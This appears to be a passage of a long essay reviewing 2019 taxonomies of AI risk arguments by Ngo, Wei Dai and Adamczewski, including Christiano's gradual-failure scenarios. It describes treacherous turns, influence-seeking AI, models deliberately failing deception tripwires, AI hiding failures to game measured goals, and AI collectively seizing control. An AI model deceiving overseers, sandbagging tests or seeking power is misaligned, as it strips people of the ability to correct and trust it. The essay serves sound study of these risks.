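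The dangers on this list have little in common except that none involves misaligned goals. Preventing a software bug from ruining a climate project requires testing, while dealing with a dictatorship requires political work, so someone who accepts this argument still doesn't know what to work on.

### The argument from large impacts

The *argument from large impacts* is the most general. Its premise is that AGI will change the world enormously, and its conclusion is that it is worth finding out how to steer the change, even if we have no idea what form it will take.

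In the weak version, AGI brings an economic jump at least as big as the industrial revolution and so affects the long-term future. Ngo cited Garfinkel's 2018 talk and its main objection, that the importance of a change is not enough unless people can influence how it goes. He guessed that AI would be easier to influence than industrialisation had been, because it would develop faster and power would be more concentrated during the transition. His guess relies on some of the speed and concentration of power in the classic argument, although the claim of a large impact depends on neither.

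The strong version starts from the claim that humans control the world to the extent they do because of their intelligence. AGI would make them the second most intelligent species on the planet, so they should expect much more intelligent entities to end up controlling their future, unless someone finds a reliable and feasible way to prevent it. Ngo wrote that nobody had found one yet. The argument doesn't depend on how takeoff happens, and would hold even if machines overtook people over fifty years. But being controlled by something more intelligent is a disaster for people only if its goals differ from theirs, or if they object to losing control as such, so the argument needs a premise about goals that Ngo's short statement of it leaves out.

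### What each argument depends on

Ngo did not sort the arguments by their premises, but his descriptions make it possible to do so.

| Argument | Does it need a discontinuity? | Does it need a single dominant AI system? | Does it need misaligned goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximisers are dangerous | It needs very fast growth, with or without a sudden jump | Yes | Yes |
| Target loading | No | No | Yes |
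| Prosaic alignment | No | No, many systems compete | Yes, except where well-aligned systems fight for their owners |
| Human safety | No | No, though it is worst when a few people hold all the power | No |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Large impacts, weak version | No | No | No |
| Large impacts, strong version | No | No | Yes, as an unstated premise |

Garfinkel's doubts about a sudden jump therefore count mainly against the first row. The last column matters more for research. Someone who accepts only the misuse argument or the weak version of the large-impacts argument has no particular reason to work on alignment, even though they would also say that AI safety is important.

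A reader named David Rooke thought that every argument on the list assumes AGI is an independent agent, a premise the table leaves out. Drexler had instead described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems each do a bounded job for someone, and Rooke said that a service is not a species. Shah replied under Ngo's post that the arguments about human safety, misuse and large impacts would still apply in Drexler's world, and that those about target loading and prosaic alignment plausibly would too. Ngo was sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions, as he had explained in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He told Rooke that if Drexler's model were right, it would greatly weaken the arguments about maximisers and target loading, somewhat weaken the one about prosaic alignment, and barely affect the rest. He and Shah disagreed slightly about target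 loading, but they agreed that the arguments about people don't require AI to be an agent.

Ngo still expected agents because some humans spend decades working towards distant goals, learning whatever skills they need and planning around other people. He thought there would be cause for significant concern if AGI were anywhere near as goal-directed. The human example shows that such minds are possible. Drexler's model is one answer to the separate question of whether developers would build them.

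### Where the distinctness test fails

One reader struggled to see the difference between the target loading problem and the prosaic alignment problem. The prosaic problem exists only because nobody knows how to make an agent that tries to do what people want, so to this reader it looked like a story about how the target loading problem could lead to catastrophe.

Ngo's test separates the target loading and prosaic alignment arguments, at least formally. Someone can accept only the target loading argument if they expect a new breakthrough to produce AGI in one laboratory, with no economic race around it. It is also possible to accept only the prosaic alignment argument, by thinking that networks learn the goals they are trained on but that developers will train them on the wrong goals, because people can reward only what they can judge. Ngo gave the second answer himself, replying that prosaic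 failure can come from inner misalignment or from "outer" misalignment, where the training objective itself is wrong.

He nevertheless conceded that the two arguments are different types of thing, and that he no longer thought his post disentangled the arguments satisfactorily. Target loading is a possible cause of misaligned goals, while prosaic alignment mostly describes what happens to a world that contains them. The test shows that a person can believe one argument without the other, but not that the arguments describe separate dangers, because two people could each believe a different one and fear the same event.

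Dai questioned the distinction between human safety and misuse, since both seemed to him to result from humans not being safe agents. If an AI pursuing a good goal carelessly invented something that destroyed the world, he argued, everybody would call it a failure of AI safety, so the same mistake by a person should count as a failure of human safety. Another reader replied that misuse involves people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, while the human safety problem is that perhaps everyone is careless or malevolent when given enough power and put in a weird enough situation.

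Ngo agreed and gave the example of a world government run by a few unusually wise and kind people, with an AGI that obeys their practical commands but can't help them with ethics. The misuse argument would no longer apply, but the human safety argument would, because nobody knows whether such a government would stay good. Conversely, someone might fear misuse under today's institutions but trust that better ones could be made to last. Dai accepted that the division made sense, though he would have called both human safety problems.

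So this pair passes too, but the arguments are connected in a way the test doesn't detect. Ngo observed that a single world authority with mass surveillance could probably solve the misuse problem. But such an authority would hold the kind of power that, according to the human safety argument, nobody can be trusted with, and it might become the permanent dictatorship on Ngo's misuse list. Someone who took only one of the arguments seriously could easily make the other problem worse.

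The test fails outright for large impacts, because anyone who believes that a maximiser will seize control of the world must also believe that AGI will have a large impact on it. Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, called large impacts the overarching problem and treated the other arguments as attempts to make it concrete. Ngo later came to see the strong version, together with maximisers, target loading and prosaic alignment, as facets of one core argument.

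### What to make of so many arguments

Ngo thought that a statement is generally more likely to be true when more arguments support it, but that weak arguments are easy to make up and a single strong one can outweigh them all. He also considered the proliferation of arguments for AI risk weak evidence against their quality, since it could be a sign of motivated thinking, especially if a field's members regard its conclusion as socially important. Garfinkel had warned of such thinking under the name "justification drift".

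Six arguments support a conclusion more strongly if they don't all depend on the same assumptions. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. If a single premise determines whether all of them are right, the chance is still 10 percent. Ngo's distinctness test doesn't separate these cases, because people can believe one argument without the others even when the same fact would refute all of them. If AI had stalled far below human ability, for example, every argument on the list would have been much weaker. Ngo recognized this problem and complained that nobody had made clear which assumptions the arguments shared.

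Readers explained the variety more charitably. David Moss distinguished between people switching to a new reason after the old one fails and several lines of evidence supporting the same conclusion. He thought the list looked more like the second case, since a powerful agent is usually dangerous in more than one way, and moving from "we can't describe what we value" to "we can't make an agent try to do it" could just be someone getting clearer about the problem. Ngo agreed that the evidence was weak but thought some of the changes didn't fit Moss's account, and he had the same disagreement with Dai.

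Another reader, cole_haus, suggested that a good outcome requires several things to go right, and that each researcher worries about whichever looks hardest. This explanation fits the arguments about goals and people well. If it is correct, the arguments add to one another, because solving one problem leaves the others in place.

Shah's explanation for the variety was the simplest. Predicting the effects of a new technology is very hard, so people who start with the same broad worry will come up with different specific scenarios. This is probably right about much of the list, and it makes the variety less suspicious. But it also means that the six arguments are less independent than they appear. If people had the worry first and found a scenario for it afterwards, the number of scenarios is hardly evidence that the worry is correct. Shah still found all of the more specific arguments fairly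 compelling. He was most worried about target loading and about maximisers, when the maximiser argument was restated in terms of goal-directedness.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Ngo's main reason for not being too troubled was a comparison he credited to Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher. Imagine people in the 1930s or early 1940s worrying about nuclear weapons before anybody had built one. Off the top of his head, Ngo named four reasons they could have given:

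- Someone might use the weapons deliberately.
- Someone might set them off by accident.
- An explosion might start a much larger chain reaction than anyone expected.
- The weapons might destabilise politics, within countries or between them.

Ngo observed that an anti-nuclear movement might have been as divided about its reasons as AI safety researchers were in 2019, and its overall concern would still have been entirely reasonable. One of his readers went further, arguing that all the arguments about AI reduce to the claim that a new technology can cause many different global catastrophes. The reader had once counted nearly a hundred such catastrophes.

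The comparison shows that a sound worry can come with a messy set of reasons, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of motivated thinking. One person could have held all four fears about nuclear weapons at the same time. The warning sign that Ngo and Garfinkel described is a change over time, in which people drop or demote the reason that first persuaded them and keep the conclusion. A closer parallel would be a movement that formed around the fear of a runaway chain reaction, learned from physicists that it would not happen, and then turned to political reasons for worry. Such a movement would have ended up right about nuclear weapons, but an observer at the time would have had good reason to ask how it reached its conclusion.

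The example also relies on hindsight, because any list of early fears about nuclear weapons looks justified now that everyone knows they were dangerous. To judge how well a long list of fears predicts danger, one would also have to examine technologies that attracted many fears but turned out fairly harmless, and Ngo did not do this.

Even in the nuclear case, it mattered a great deal which reason was correct. The chain reaction called for a calculation, accidental detonation for safer designs, and deliberate use for diplomacy. People who agreed only that the bomb was worrying would not have known which to work on. Ngo similarly thought the AI safety community was still confused about the problem it faced. He asked for public writing that described how people might deploy advanced AI and what could then go wrong, and he wanted each research agenda to state which problem it addressed and what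 it assumed. Dai replied that the list had left out an argument he had been making for years, based on the difficulty of philosophy. Two months later he posted his own list.

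## Wei Dai's list of sources of AI risk, from March 2019

Dai posted *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* on 21 March 2019, after spending a couple of hours writing down 26 sources of risk. He wanted the list to be complete enough that if none of them happened, most of the existential risk from AI would be gone, as far as anyone could tell. He asked readers whether he had missed anything important.

This was a more ambitious aim than Ngo's. Ngo separated the arguments he had heard, and his descriptions would have been just as accurate if he had left one out. Dai's claim fails if a single large source of risk is missing. Let C be an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and let S mean that at least one listed source occurs. Then

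P(C) = P(C and S) + P(C and not S)

and Dai wanted a list that makes the last term close to zero. He did not claim that any one item would guarantee a catastrophe. People might have too little time to make AI safe, for example, and still get lucky.

One reader proposed an entry for "something we haven't thought of", which would make the list complete without helping anyone decide what to do. Some of Dai's items are nearly as broad, such as the possibility that the most competitive type of AI is too hard to align or use safely. Another reader thought the best defence against unlisted risks was to find simple measures that deal with several listed ones at once. For instance, an AI system might inspect every program for harm before running it. Someone else objected that a thorough inspection may be almost the same as running the program, so it could do the harm it was meant to prevent.

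### The 26 items in six groups

Dai did not group the items, but most of them fit under six headings.

| Group | Items on the original list |
|---|---|
| Too little time or coordination | Too little time or money for safety work; too little global coordination; AI that advances dangerous technology faster than the wisdom to use it; computing power that is too cheap |
| Wrong goals and faulty design | Misspecified or wrongly learned goals; inner optimisers; machine learning that favours easily measured goals; influence-seeking behaviour; coding errors; systems that stop being safe in new conditions; errors that creep in as AI systems modify themselves |
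| Philosophical error | Mistakes about the nature of morality; mistakes about how philosophy works; other philosophical mistakes in AI design; bad reasoning about agents with whom an AI has no causal contact; ethical disasters before people reach moral maturity; "mind crime"; locking in values too early |
| Corrupted human values | Intentional corruption; unintentional corruption; AI that does too little to protect people from their own philosophical mistakes |
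| Competition | A treacherous turn or loss of property rights; gradual loss of influence; a competitive advantage for goal-directed AI; the most competitive AI being too hard to align |
| Conflict between AI systems | Extortion |

The intelligence explosion, which connected the parts of the classic argument, appears only in the first item, as one example of what could leave too little time for safety work. The other example is an AI race, so even that item would remain if an explosion were ruled out, although several others would become easier to deal with.

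The design faults on the list include coding errors. Dai's example was a programmer who accidentally puts a minus sign in front of an AI system's utility function, so that the system pursues the worst outcomes instead of the best. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI risk researcher, pointed to a real case at OpenAI, where a bug reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training the language model GPT-2.

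Mind crime is a philosophical error about what counts as a victim. An AI system might predict people's behavior by simulating them in such detail that the simulations can suffer. Its designers could cause enormous harm this way without knowing it.

Dai thought it would be easy to train AI to intentionally corrupt human values, because a manipulator can check whether people have accepted the new values or started doing more profitable things. Ngo later questioned whether anyone's values are easy to check. His objection is weaker against the second test, since a company can easily count how many people buy its product.

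One of the competition items concerns AI systems that pursue explicit goals. Dai suspected that such systems would find it easier than people do to cooperate and to resist manipulation, and so could outcompete groups that used safer designs. Ngo replied that differences in intelligence between systems would probably matter more than easier coordination. He also noted that putting all of a country's resources under AI systems loyal to one person would make that person a dictator, which other people would resist.

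Extortion could be a problem even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. The more weight a system gives to human welfare, the more a rival can gain by threatening to cause suffering.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

More than a quarter of the items concern philosophical error. They reflect the argument that Dai thought Ngo had missed, which he posted first as a comment under Ngo's taxonomy and then separately. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, started from the premise that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. At first he could think of only three ways this might go well:

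1. People solve all the important problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. They program that understanding into AI, which then solves the problems itself.
3. AI learns to do philosophy from people, or consults simulations of them.

Others had since suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic:

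4. Humanity stops technological progress some time after AI arrives but before it colonises space, and spends thousands or millions of years on the questions.
5. AI systems are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users. Enough users care about philosophy, and their systems keep them safe until they have found the answers. Nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

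Dai thought that competition, poor coordination and human weakness would make it hard to reach any of these outcomes without something going wrong.

A reader called Shmi dismissed this as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that people's repeated failure to find an easy route is some evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi agreed, but gave a counterexample from physics. Soviet physicists rejected an approach for years because of a mathematical flaw called the Landau pole, yet the approach led to the most precise theory in physics, which is still mathematically inconsistent. Perhaps AI alignment could also succeed without settling its foundations. But physicists had experiments showing that their theory worked despite the flaw, and nobody has a similar test for an answer in ethics.

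William_S, another reader, asked whether the hard questions had to be answered to achieve a good future or only the best possible one. Dai conceded a significant chance that people would get lucky and need only easy answers, but he did not want to rely on it. He was partly concerned that humanity might be able to influence universes far larger than its own, and would lose that opportunity if it never understood how. William_S accepted this as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as a reason to think the future was doomed without it.

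Rohin Shah was most optimistic about the fifth route. Dai replied that it requires users whose values stay intact, but competing companies would sell AI that does whatever its users ask. If the systems answered to overseers instead, he argued, the overseers would have enough power to be corrupted by it. Even a cautious system that checked with a person before acting might corrupt that person with its questions. Shah thought that policy could address deliberate manipulation, and that people could use corrigible AI to work on the rest, including metaphilosophy.

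Their remaining disagreement was about whether AI would speed up philosophy as much as technology. Dai doubted it, because developers would spend more on the technical abilities that customers pay for, and the obvious ways to train AI in philosophy seemed risky. Shah guessed that the gap between philosophy and technology might narrow, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and AI would have more room to improve on them, but he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. Dai's point about spending seems stronger because it relies on an incentive that already exists.

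In a later interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai was still discussing whether the wisdom of AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding and science. But elsewhere he has raised the possibility that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophy mostly doesn't have to wait for experiments. Without experiments, though, people have only their own judgement to check the results, and Dai has also warned that it may be easier for AI to game that judgement than to make real progress.

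### One failure counted three times

Dai wanted the list to emphasise that AI risk is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things could cause a catastrophe. Kaj Sotala had already used the word in the title of a paper, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. Dai admitted that his items overlapped. Some were causes or subcategories of others, and he had often given a source its own number just to make it more noticeable.

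Suppose a company trains an AI system to run its sales department. Gaining influence within the company helps the system score well in training, so it learns to pursue influence for its own sake and plans how to get more. The system has a wrongly learned goal, is an inner optimiser, and shows influence-seeking behaviour. Dai lists these as three separate items, though he suspected that the last was a combination of the other two.

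Now suppose that this failure has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that none of the three items could happen in any other way. Each item then has a probability of 10 percent. Adding them gives 30 percent, and treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The right answer is 10 percent, as the full formula shows:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

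= 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1

If each of the 26 items on the list had a probability of 4 percent, adding the probabilities would give 104 percent, which is impossible. Without knowing how the items overlap, one could conclude only that the chance of at least one happening is between 4 and 100 percent.

The list still works as a safety check despite the overlap between its entries, since ruling out the same failure three times does no harm. But the overlap matters to anyone who wants to estimate the total risk or divide money between problems.

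It also matters to an argument that Dai made later. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025), he listed the idea that disjunctive risks make a long pause in AI development surprisingly valuable compared with a short one. He illustrated it elsewhere with a formula. Let the chance of solving one problem during a pause of x years be

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

This chance is 50 percent with no pause, 75 percent after ten years and 87.5 percent after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. If a good future requires solving four such problems, the chance is f(x)⁴, which is about 6, 32 and 59 percent, and the second decade then adds slightly more than the first. But multiplying the chances assumes that the problems are independent. If one insight would solve all four, the first calculation applies, and the second decade again adds half as much as the first. The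 philosopher William MacAskill, who was debating Dai, expected the early part of a pause to help most.

Ngo raised a different objection with Dai in May 2020. He thought that almost all arguments about the future fail because they need new concepts that may turn out not to make sense. He said that most of Dai's items had not received even one critical blog post, and he took the length of the list, about thirty items, as a sign that their average quality was low. He suspected that people believed the weaker ones because the better-known arguments made them seem credible. He asked whether they would still be convincing if Yudkowsky were wrong about intelligence explosions and Christiano were wrong about influence-seeking AI. Dai replied that he had written many of them with that scenario in mind.

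Metaphilosophy was Ngo's main example of a suspect concept. He suggested that someone living a thousand years ago might have said that progress on "metatheology" was the most important thing. Dai compared Ngo's standard to that of a person before the nuclear age who worries only about bombs that might ignite the atmosphere, because nobody has worked out the other dangers in enough detail. Each standard suits a different purpose. A poorly understood danger can belong on a checklist, where the serious mistake is leaving something out, even if it doesn't deserve a high probability.

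### Nine additions and an unfinished encyclopedia

The list grew to 35 items between June 2019 and August 2021.

- **June 2019:** Dai added four. William Saunders suggested two of them: that nobody learns to handle many people with many AI systems, even after solving alignment for one person and one system, and that a group with a narrow range of values controls AI. Michael Cohen suggested that nobody can give an AI system any goal about the real world. Dai's own addition was that the economics of AGI concentrates power among its human overseers.
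- **February 2020:** commitment races, in which someone binds themselves to a course of action too early, or hesitates unwisely, with disastrous results.
- **March 2020:** "demons in imperfect search", a close relative of inner optimisers.
- **October 2020:** persuasion tools or other narrow AI that ruin a society's ability to reason together.
- **August 2021:** narrow AI that lets many people destroy the world, for example by making weapons of mass destruction much cheaper, and a world with many powerful actors who have reason to cause devastating harm.

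Cohen explained his suggestion by imagining a magic box that displays the true amount of good in the world. He argued that even with such a box, nobody knows how to build an agent that would increase the good instead of tampering with the camera that reads the display.

The additions give mixed evidence about Dai's original claim. Commitment races mostly repeat earlier items, as Kokotajlo acknowledged when he proposed them. The concentration of power among overseers was a real omission, because it could happen with AI systems that work exactly as their owners intend. Readers also made suggestions that never became numbered items. One was that an AI system might learn human values correctly but fail to carry them over when its picture of the world changes. Another reader had drawn a map of AI failures and thought people could imagine about a hundred.

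Kokotajlo had told Dai that the list deserved constant updating, and that he would do it himself someday if Dai didn't. He imagined a website on which each risk had a catchy name, a short explanation, a memorable example and links to the literature, with the overlaps removed. Dai said he was too easily distracted for long-term maintenance and asked the site's administrators to give Kokotajlo editing rights. In January 2020, Kokotajlo found himself listed as a co-author, which is why the list now appears as Dai and Kokotajlo (2019). He joked that this would motivate him, but later reported that it hadn't, and that he had made one or two edits but nothing like the encyclopedia he had planned.

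Lack of time and the difficulty of organising the material both made the website hard to build. When a reader offered years later to build it, Kokotajlo replied that somebody first had to reorganise the material, perhaps as a gigantic Venn diagram. The reader made a prototype and hoped to turn it into a wiki with a page for each risk, but did not know how to represent the connections between the risks. Dai had left the same task for later in 2019, when he suggested turning the list into a graph once it was finished.

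Later reference works avoided the problem by having narrower aims. AISafety.info's *What are the main sources of AI existential risk?* condenses many of Dai's items into a short answer, grouped by how AI could become dangerous, what could make disaster harder to avoid, and how human values could lose influence afterwards. It presents these as plausible contributors to the risk and doesn't aim to be complete. It also leaves out mind crime and extortion. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, from August 2022, uses a diagram, which its author called a quick attempt and not fully satisfying. The repository that the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has the regular updates that Kokotajlo wanted. It links each risk to its source document, with quotations and page numbers, and sorts the risks by cause and by domain. But it collects risks that other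 people have published, so it can be accurate and still be incomplete.

By November 2025, Dai had written another long list, of problems he had tried to make other people see. He doubted that even the greatest plausible effort would communicate all of them to the people who mattered. He thought it might do more good to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see, and that acting only on the known ones is therefore very risky.

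## Tom Adamczewski's account of a shift, May 2019

Ngo and Dai had sorted the reasons for worry as they stood in early 2019. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski asked which of the reasons depend on the assumption that AI capability will jump suddenly. He wrote the piece in February 2019 at the Governance of AI Programme, part of the Oxford institute where Garfinkel worked. He was about to start another job and did not expect to have time to revise it, so in May he posted the February text on his blog "despite significant flaws".

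Adamczewski credited Garfinkel with many of the ideas, so where the piece agrees with Garfinkel's 2018 talk, it adds little independent support. Ngo reposted the piece with a long summary for other researchers to discuss. One reader hesitated to comment, guessing that people had already argued over it at length in a private Google document. The reader also thought some of its open questions had fairly obvious answers.

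### What depends on a jump

According to Adamczewski, the argument of *Superintelligence* treats the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend) as the source of the danger, assumes a discontinuity, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. He argued that the conclusion depends on the discontinuity because three steps of the argument rely on it.

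One is decisive strategic advantage. To dominate the world, an AI system has to be much stronger than everything that might oppose it, including other AI systems. If progress is gradual, its rivals are only slightly weaker and can hold it in check together, but a sudden jump leaves them too far behind to do so.

Another is the claim that people cannot solve alignment by trial and error. Gradual progress would let them learn from small accidents before facing a system that could cause a catastrophe. After a jump, they would face such a system without having practised on anything close to it. Adamczewski thought a moderate jump might lead to accidents that kill thousands of people, but that only a very large one seemed likely to produce a single moment in which AI causes an existential catastrophe.

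The treacherous turn also relies on a jump because, as Garfinkel argued, gradual progress should expose clumsy deception before expert deception. *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates this with developers who keep testing a large model on "tripwires", tasks designed to reveal deception. This works if the model does its best on every task, but a model that recognised the tripwires as tests could fail them on purpose.

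The steps about trial and error and the treacherous turn depend on how long AI spends at each level of capability. A jump would make that time short, but so could fast, continuous growth. AI could go from clumsy to expert deception within months without any jump. Someone who rejects the jump therefore still has to say how fast progress will be before dismissing these steps.

### Pulling ahead without a jump

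A few months later, Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed the step about domination. He accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world. His argument ran as follows:

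1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be worth as much.
3. Projects can keep secrets for that long. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

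Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the rest of the world discovers 10 ideas a year, a project with 30 ideas that nobody else has is three years ahead. If the rest of the world speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead. The project can build up secrets that quickly only if it makes a large part of the world's progress itself. If it mostly relies on public discoveries, its rivals speed up along with it.

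He still thought that one project might get far enough ahead. He guessed that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years probably could. Christiano agreed that a major nation could pull ahead and win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Adamczewski's claim therefore seems slightly too strong. A single system or project can gain a decisive advantage without a jump, but only if an unusually large share of research happens in one place.

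### Two different gaps

Adamczewski identified Christiano and Grace as the main proponents of an argument that keeps the alignment problem but does not assume the jump. They argued that unless people solve alignment before advanced AI spreads through the economy, human values will eventually have little influence on the future. In his summary of the post, Shah noted that this argument depends on the difference between AIs and humans, while decisive strategic advantage depends on the difference between the most intelligent agent and its closest rivals.

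To see how far apart these can be, suppose that one scale could measure everybody's power, that humanity has 100 units in total, and that ten AI systems exist.

| Situation | Humanity | Leading AI | Nine other AIs combined | Leading AI compared with everyone else combined | Humanity's share of all power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a sudden jump | 100 | 1,000 | 18 | 8.5 times as strong | 9% |
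| Gradual progress, early | 100 | 110 | 900 | 0.11 times as strong | 9% |
| Gradual progress, later | 100 | 1,100 | 9,000 | 0.12 times as strong | 1% |

Humanity has the same share of power after the jump as it does early in the gradual case, but one AI can overpower everyone else only after the jump. As gradual progress continues, every AI becomes ten times as strong. This brings the leading AI hardly any closer to dominating the world, but it reduces humanity's share to 1 percent.

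The last column counts all the power of AI systems as lost to people, which is right only if the systems pursue goals that people don't share. If the systems all did what people wanted, humanity would in effect hold all the power in the table, so the gradual argument still depends on the alignment problem.

### Losing influence by degrees

Christiano had described this possibility in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). He expected AI to make economic growth much faster and wages much lower. More speculatively, he thought human values might no longer be the only thing steering the future. He did not expect any of these changes to come in discrete jumps.

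Christiano argued that today almost nothing except people pushes the world systematically towards a goal. Companies also have goals, but a company like PepsiCo is a group of people working for other people, so it would be surprising to find it controlling 30 percent of all resources in pursuit of a mission that no human cared about. An automated company might not have the same limits. He also did not think people could supervise everything closely, since a fraction of 7 billion people would have to manage AIs equivalent to 7 trillion knowledge workers. Unsupervised AIs would outnumber and outperform the ones that people managed.

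He thought that most people would not care much about this and that the machines might argue persuasively for their own rights. But he considered it the easiest of the three changes to prevent through coordination, because people would lose much less from regulation than from giving up fast growth or automated work.

Christiano gave a fuller, two-part account in *What failure looks like*, which he published in March 2019, after Adamczewski had written his piece but before it came out.

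Part I concerns goals that are easy to measure. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants in the same way, because it has no quick way to measure success. AI widens this gap by testing a huge number of strategies. A police force can use AI to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer, but eventually the best way to do so is to hide failures and suppress complaints. Investors who try to change the world with their profits end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

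For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Later the world becomes too complex for people to correct, so they automate the correction, which is also optimized for something easy to measure. People do get richer for some time, and thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

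Part II is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out many ways of making decisions and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence and understands its situation will score well, because good performance gets it more influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He thought they might be common, because a wide variety of goals would lead a system to seek influence and the intended goal is a narrow target. But he also thought that training, which changes systems gradually, might give them roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

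If developers then favour systems that seem nice, they reward the ones that are best at seeming nice. These systems are useful most of the time, but occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and disappears. If people are good at stopping small failures, though, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a proper solution.

In Part II, which Christiano called "going out with a bang", people eventually depend on AI so much that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. The systems then have less reason to cooperate. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a few failures, which cause more. The end could also come without violence, when military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

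This is a treacherous turn without a discontinuity. Capability grows smoothly, but the systems' behaviour changes abruptly once they can get away with it. The systems also don't need a dominant leader. Early in the table's gradual case, the ten AIs have a total of 1,010 units against humanity's 100, so they could overpower people together, though none could alone. By Adamczewski's reasoning, such a turn should still have some warning signs, and Christiano's account includes several. Christiano worried that people would not respond to them well enough.

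Adamczewski observed that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether to call these harms an existential risk. Indecision makes sense for the 2014 version, in which Christiano allowed that machines might have worthwhile values of their own, but less sense for Part II, which ends with people permanently losing control. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the standard argument in order to criticise it, and includes both routes: AI might destroy humanity rapidly, or it might gradually gain control of the future by accumulating power and resources.

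### Whether people could fix it early

Adamczewski asked why people wouldn't correct misaligned systems before the systems became very powerful. Shah objected that people might see the misalignment and still find it hard to fix, and that they might keep using the system because it was "aligned enough" to be useful at that level of capability.

A company might find that its AI tutor gives pupils slightly flattering marks. The harm is small and every remedy the company tries makes the tutor less popular, so it keeps selling the tutor and builds the next version the same way. The flaw then reaches systems with much more responsibility, even though nobody has hidden anything.

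Another reader agreed that slower progress would make the problem easier but disagreed about how slow it would need to be. They were fairly confident about a takeoff lasting 200 years and less confident the faster it was. Accidents might get worse for decades while countries argued about the cause. Some countries might ban the research, and others might speed it up in the hope that smarter systems would help with alignment.

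Adamczewski's objection is strongest for failures that hurt the customer, because the customer will complain or stop paying. It is much weaker for the failures in Part I, which look like success by whatever measure the customer uses. Shah's reply seems right for those failures.

Shah nevertheless expected people to cope. He admitted that this was mostly general faith in humanity, since nobody had a good account of why the problem would not arise or how people would fix it. In a later issue of his newsletter, *AN 80*, he argued more specifically that nobody wants to build unaligned AI, so people will see problems in advance and solve them. He thought the disagreement probably depended on whether machine learning researchers would find real solutions or apply patches that stop working as systems improve. Part I describes what happens if they rely on patches, with people choosing better and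 better measures until the job becomes too hard for them.

### Misuse, war and value erosion

Adamczewski also discussed three risks unrelated to alignment. People might misuse AI, AI might make war between great powers more likely, and competition might erode what people value. He thought none of these risks relied crucially on a discontinuity, and that they would rarely be existential in scale. He asked why AI should be more worrying in these three respects than any other important technology, and noted that nobody had worked out the arguments in detail.

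Misuse includes attacks by malicious people and, in Shah's summary, governments using AI to make totalitarian rule more secure. Criminals have found uses for most powerful technologies, so anyone arguing that AI is special would have to show that it helps attackers more than defenders. Misuse by governments is a better answer to Adamczewski's question, because dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and AI might replace them.

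The argument about war needs a mechanism, and one candidate is that AI could help a country destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Luisa Rodriguez, presenting a podcast interview on the subject, reported two guests' doubts about this. A country can't test a first strike on the actual target, so it can hardly be confident of success, and even a strike that was 95 percent effective would leave the stakes much as they were. For example, an enemy with 400 warheads would still have 20.

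Even without a discontinuity, a country might start a war because it feared what its rival was about to build. But one of Adamczewski's readers pointed out that arms races depend on people expecting sudden growth in capability to reward whoever moves first. The argument about war may therefore still require that governments believe a discontinuity is coming.

Value erosion is the gradual loss of what people care about because competition rewards giving it up. For example, some companies might keep human managers on principle and lose their customers to companies that don't. Human managers would disappear even though every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Better alignment would not prevent this loss. In Christiano's scenarios, by contrast, the systems pursue the wrong goals. Competition had similar effects long before AI, as in Garfinkel's example of early farming. But companies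 that need workers have to leave them some of what they value, and AI could make the erosion worse by removing that limit.

Another reader feared nearly the opposite, that formally writing human values into AI and enforcing them could make values less diverse. If so, this approach to alignment might cause some of the loss that people hope to avoid.

Shah thought all these risks deserved more investigation but had no idea how likely they were. Later surveys asked researchers to estimate the probability of such scenarios.

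### Which argument moves whom

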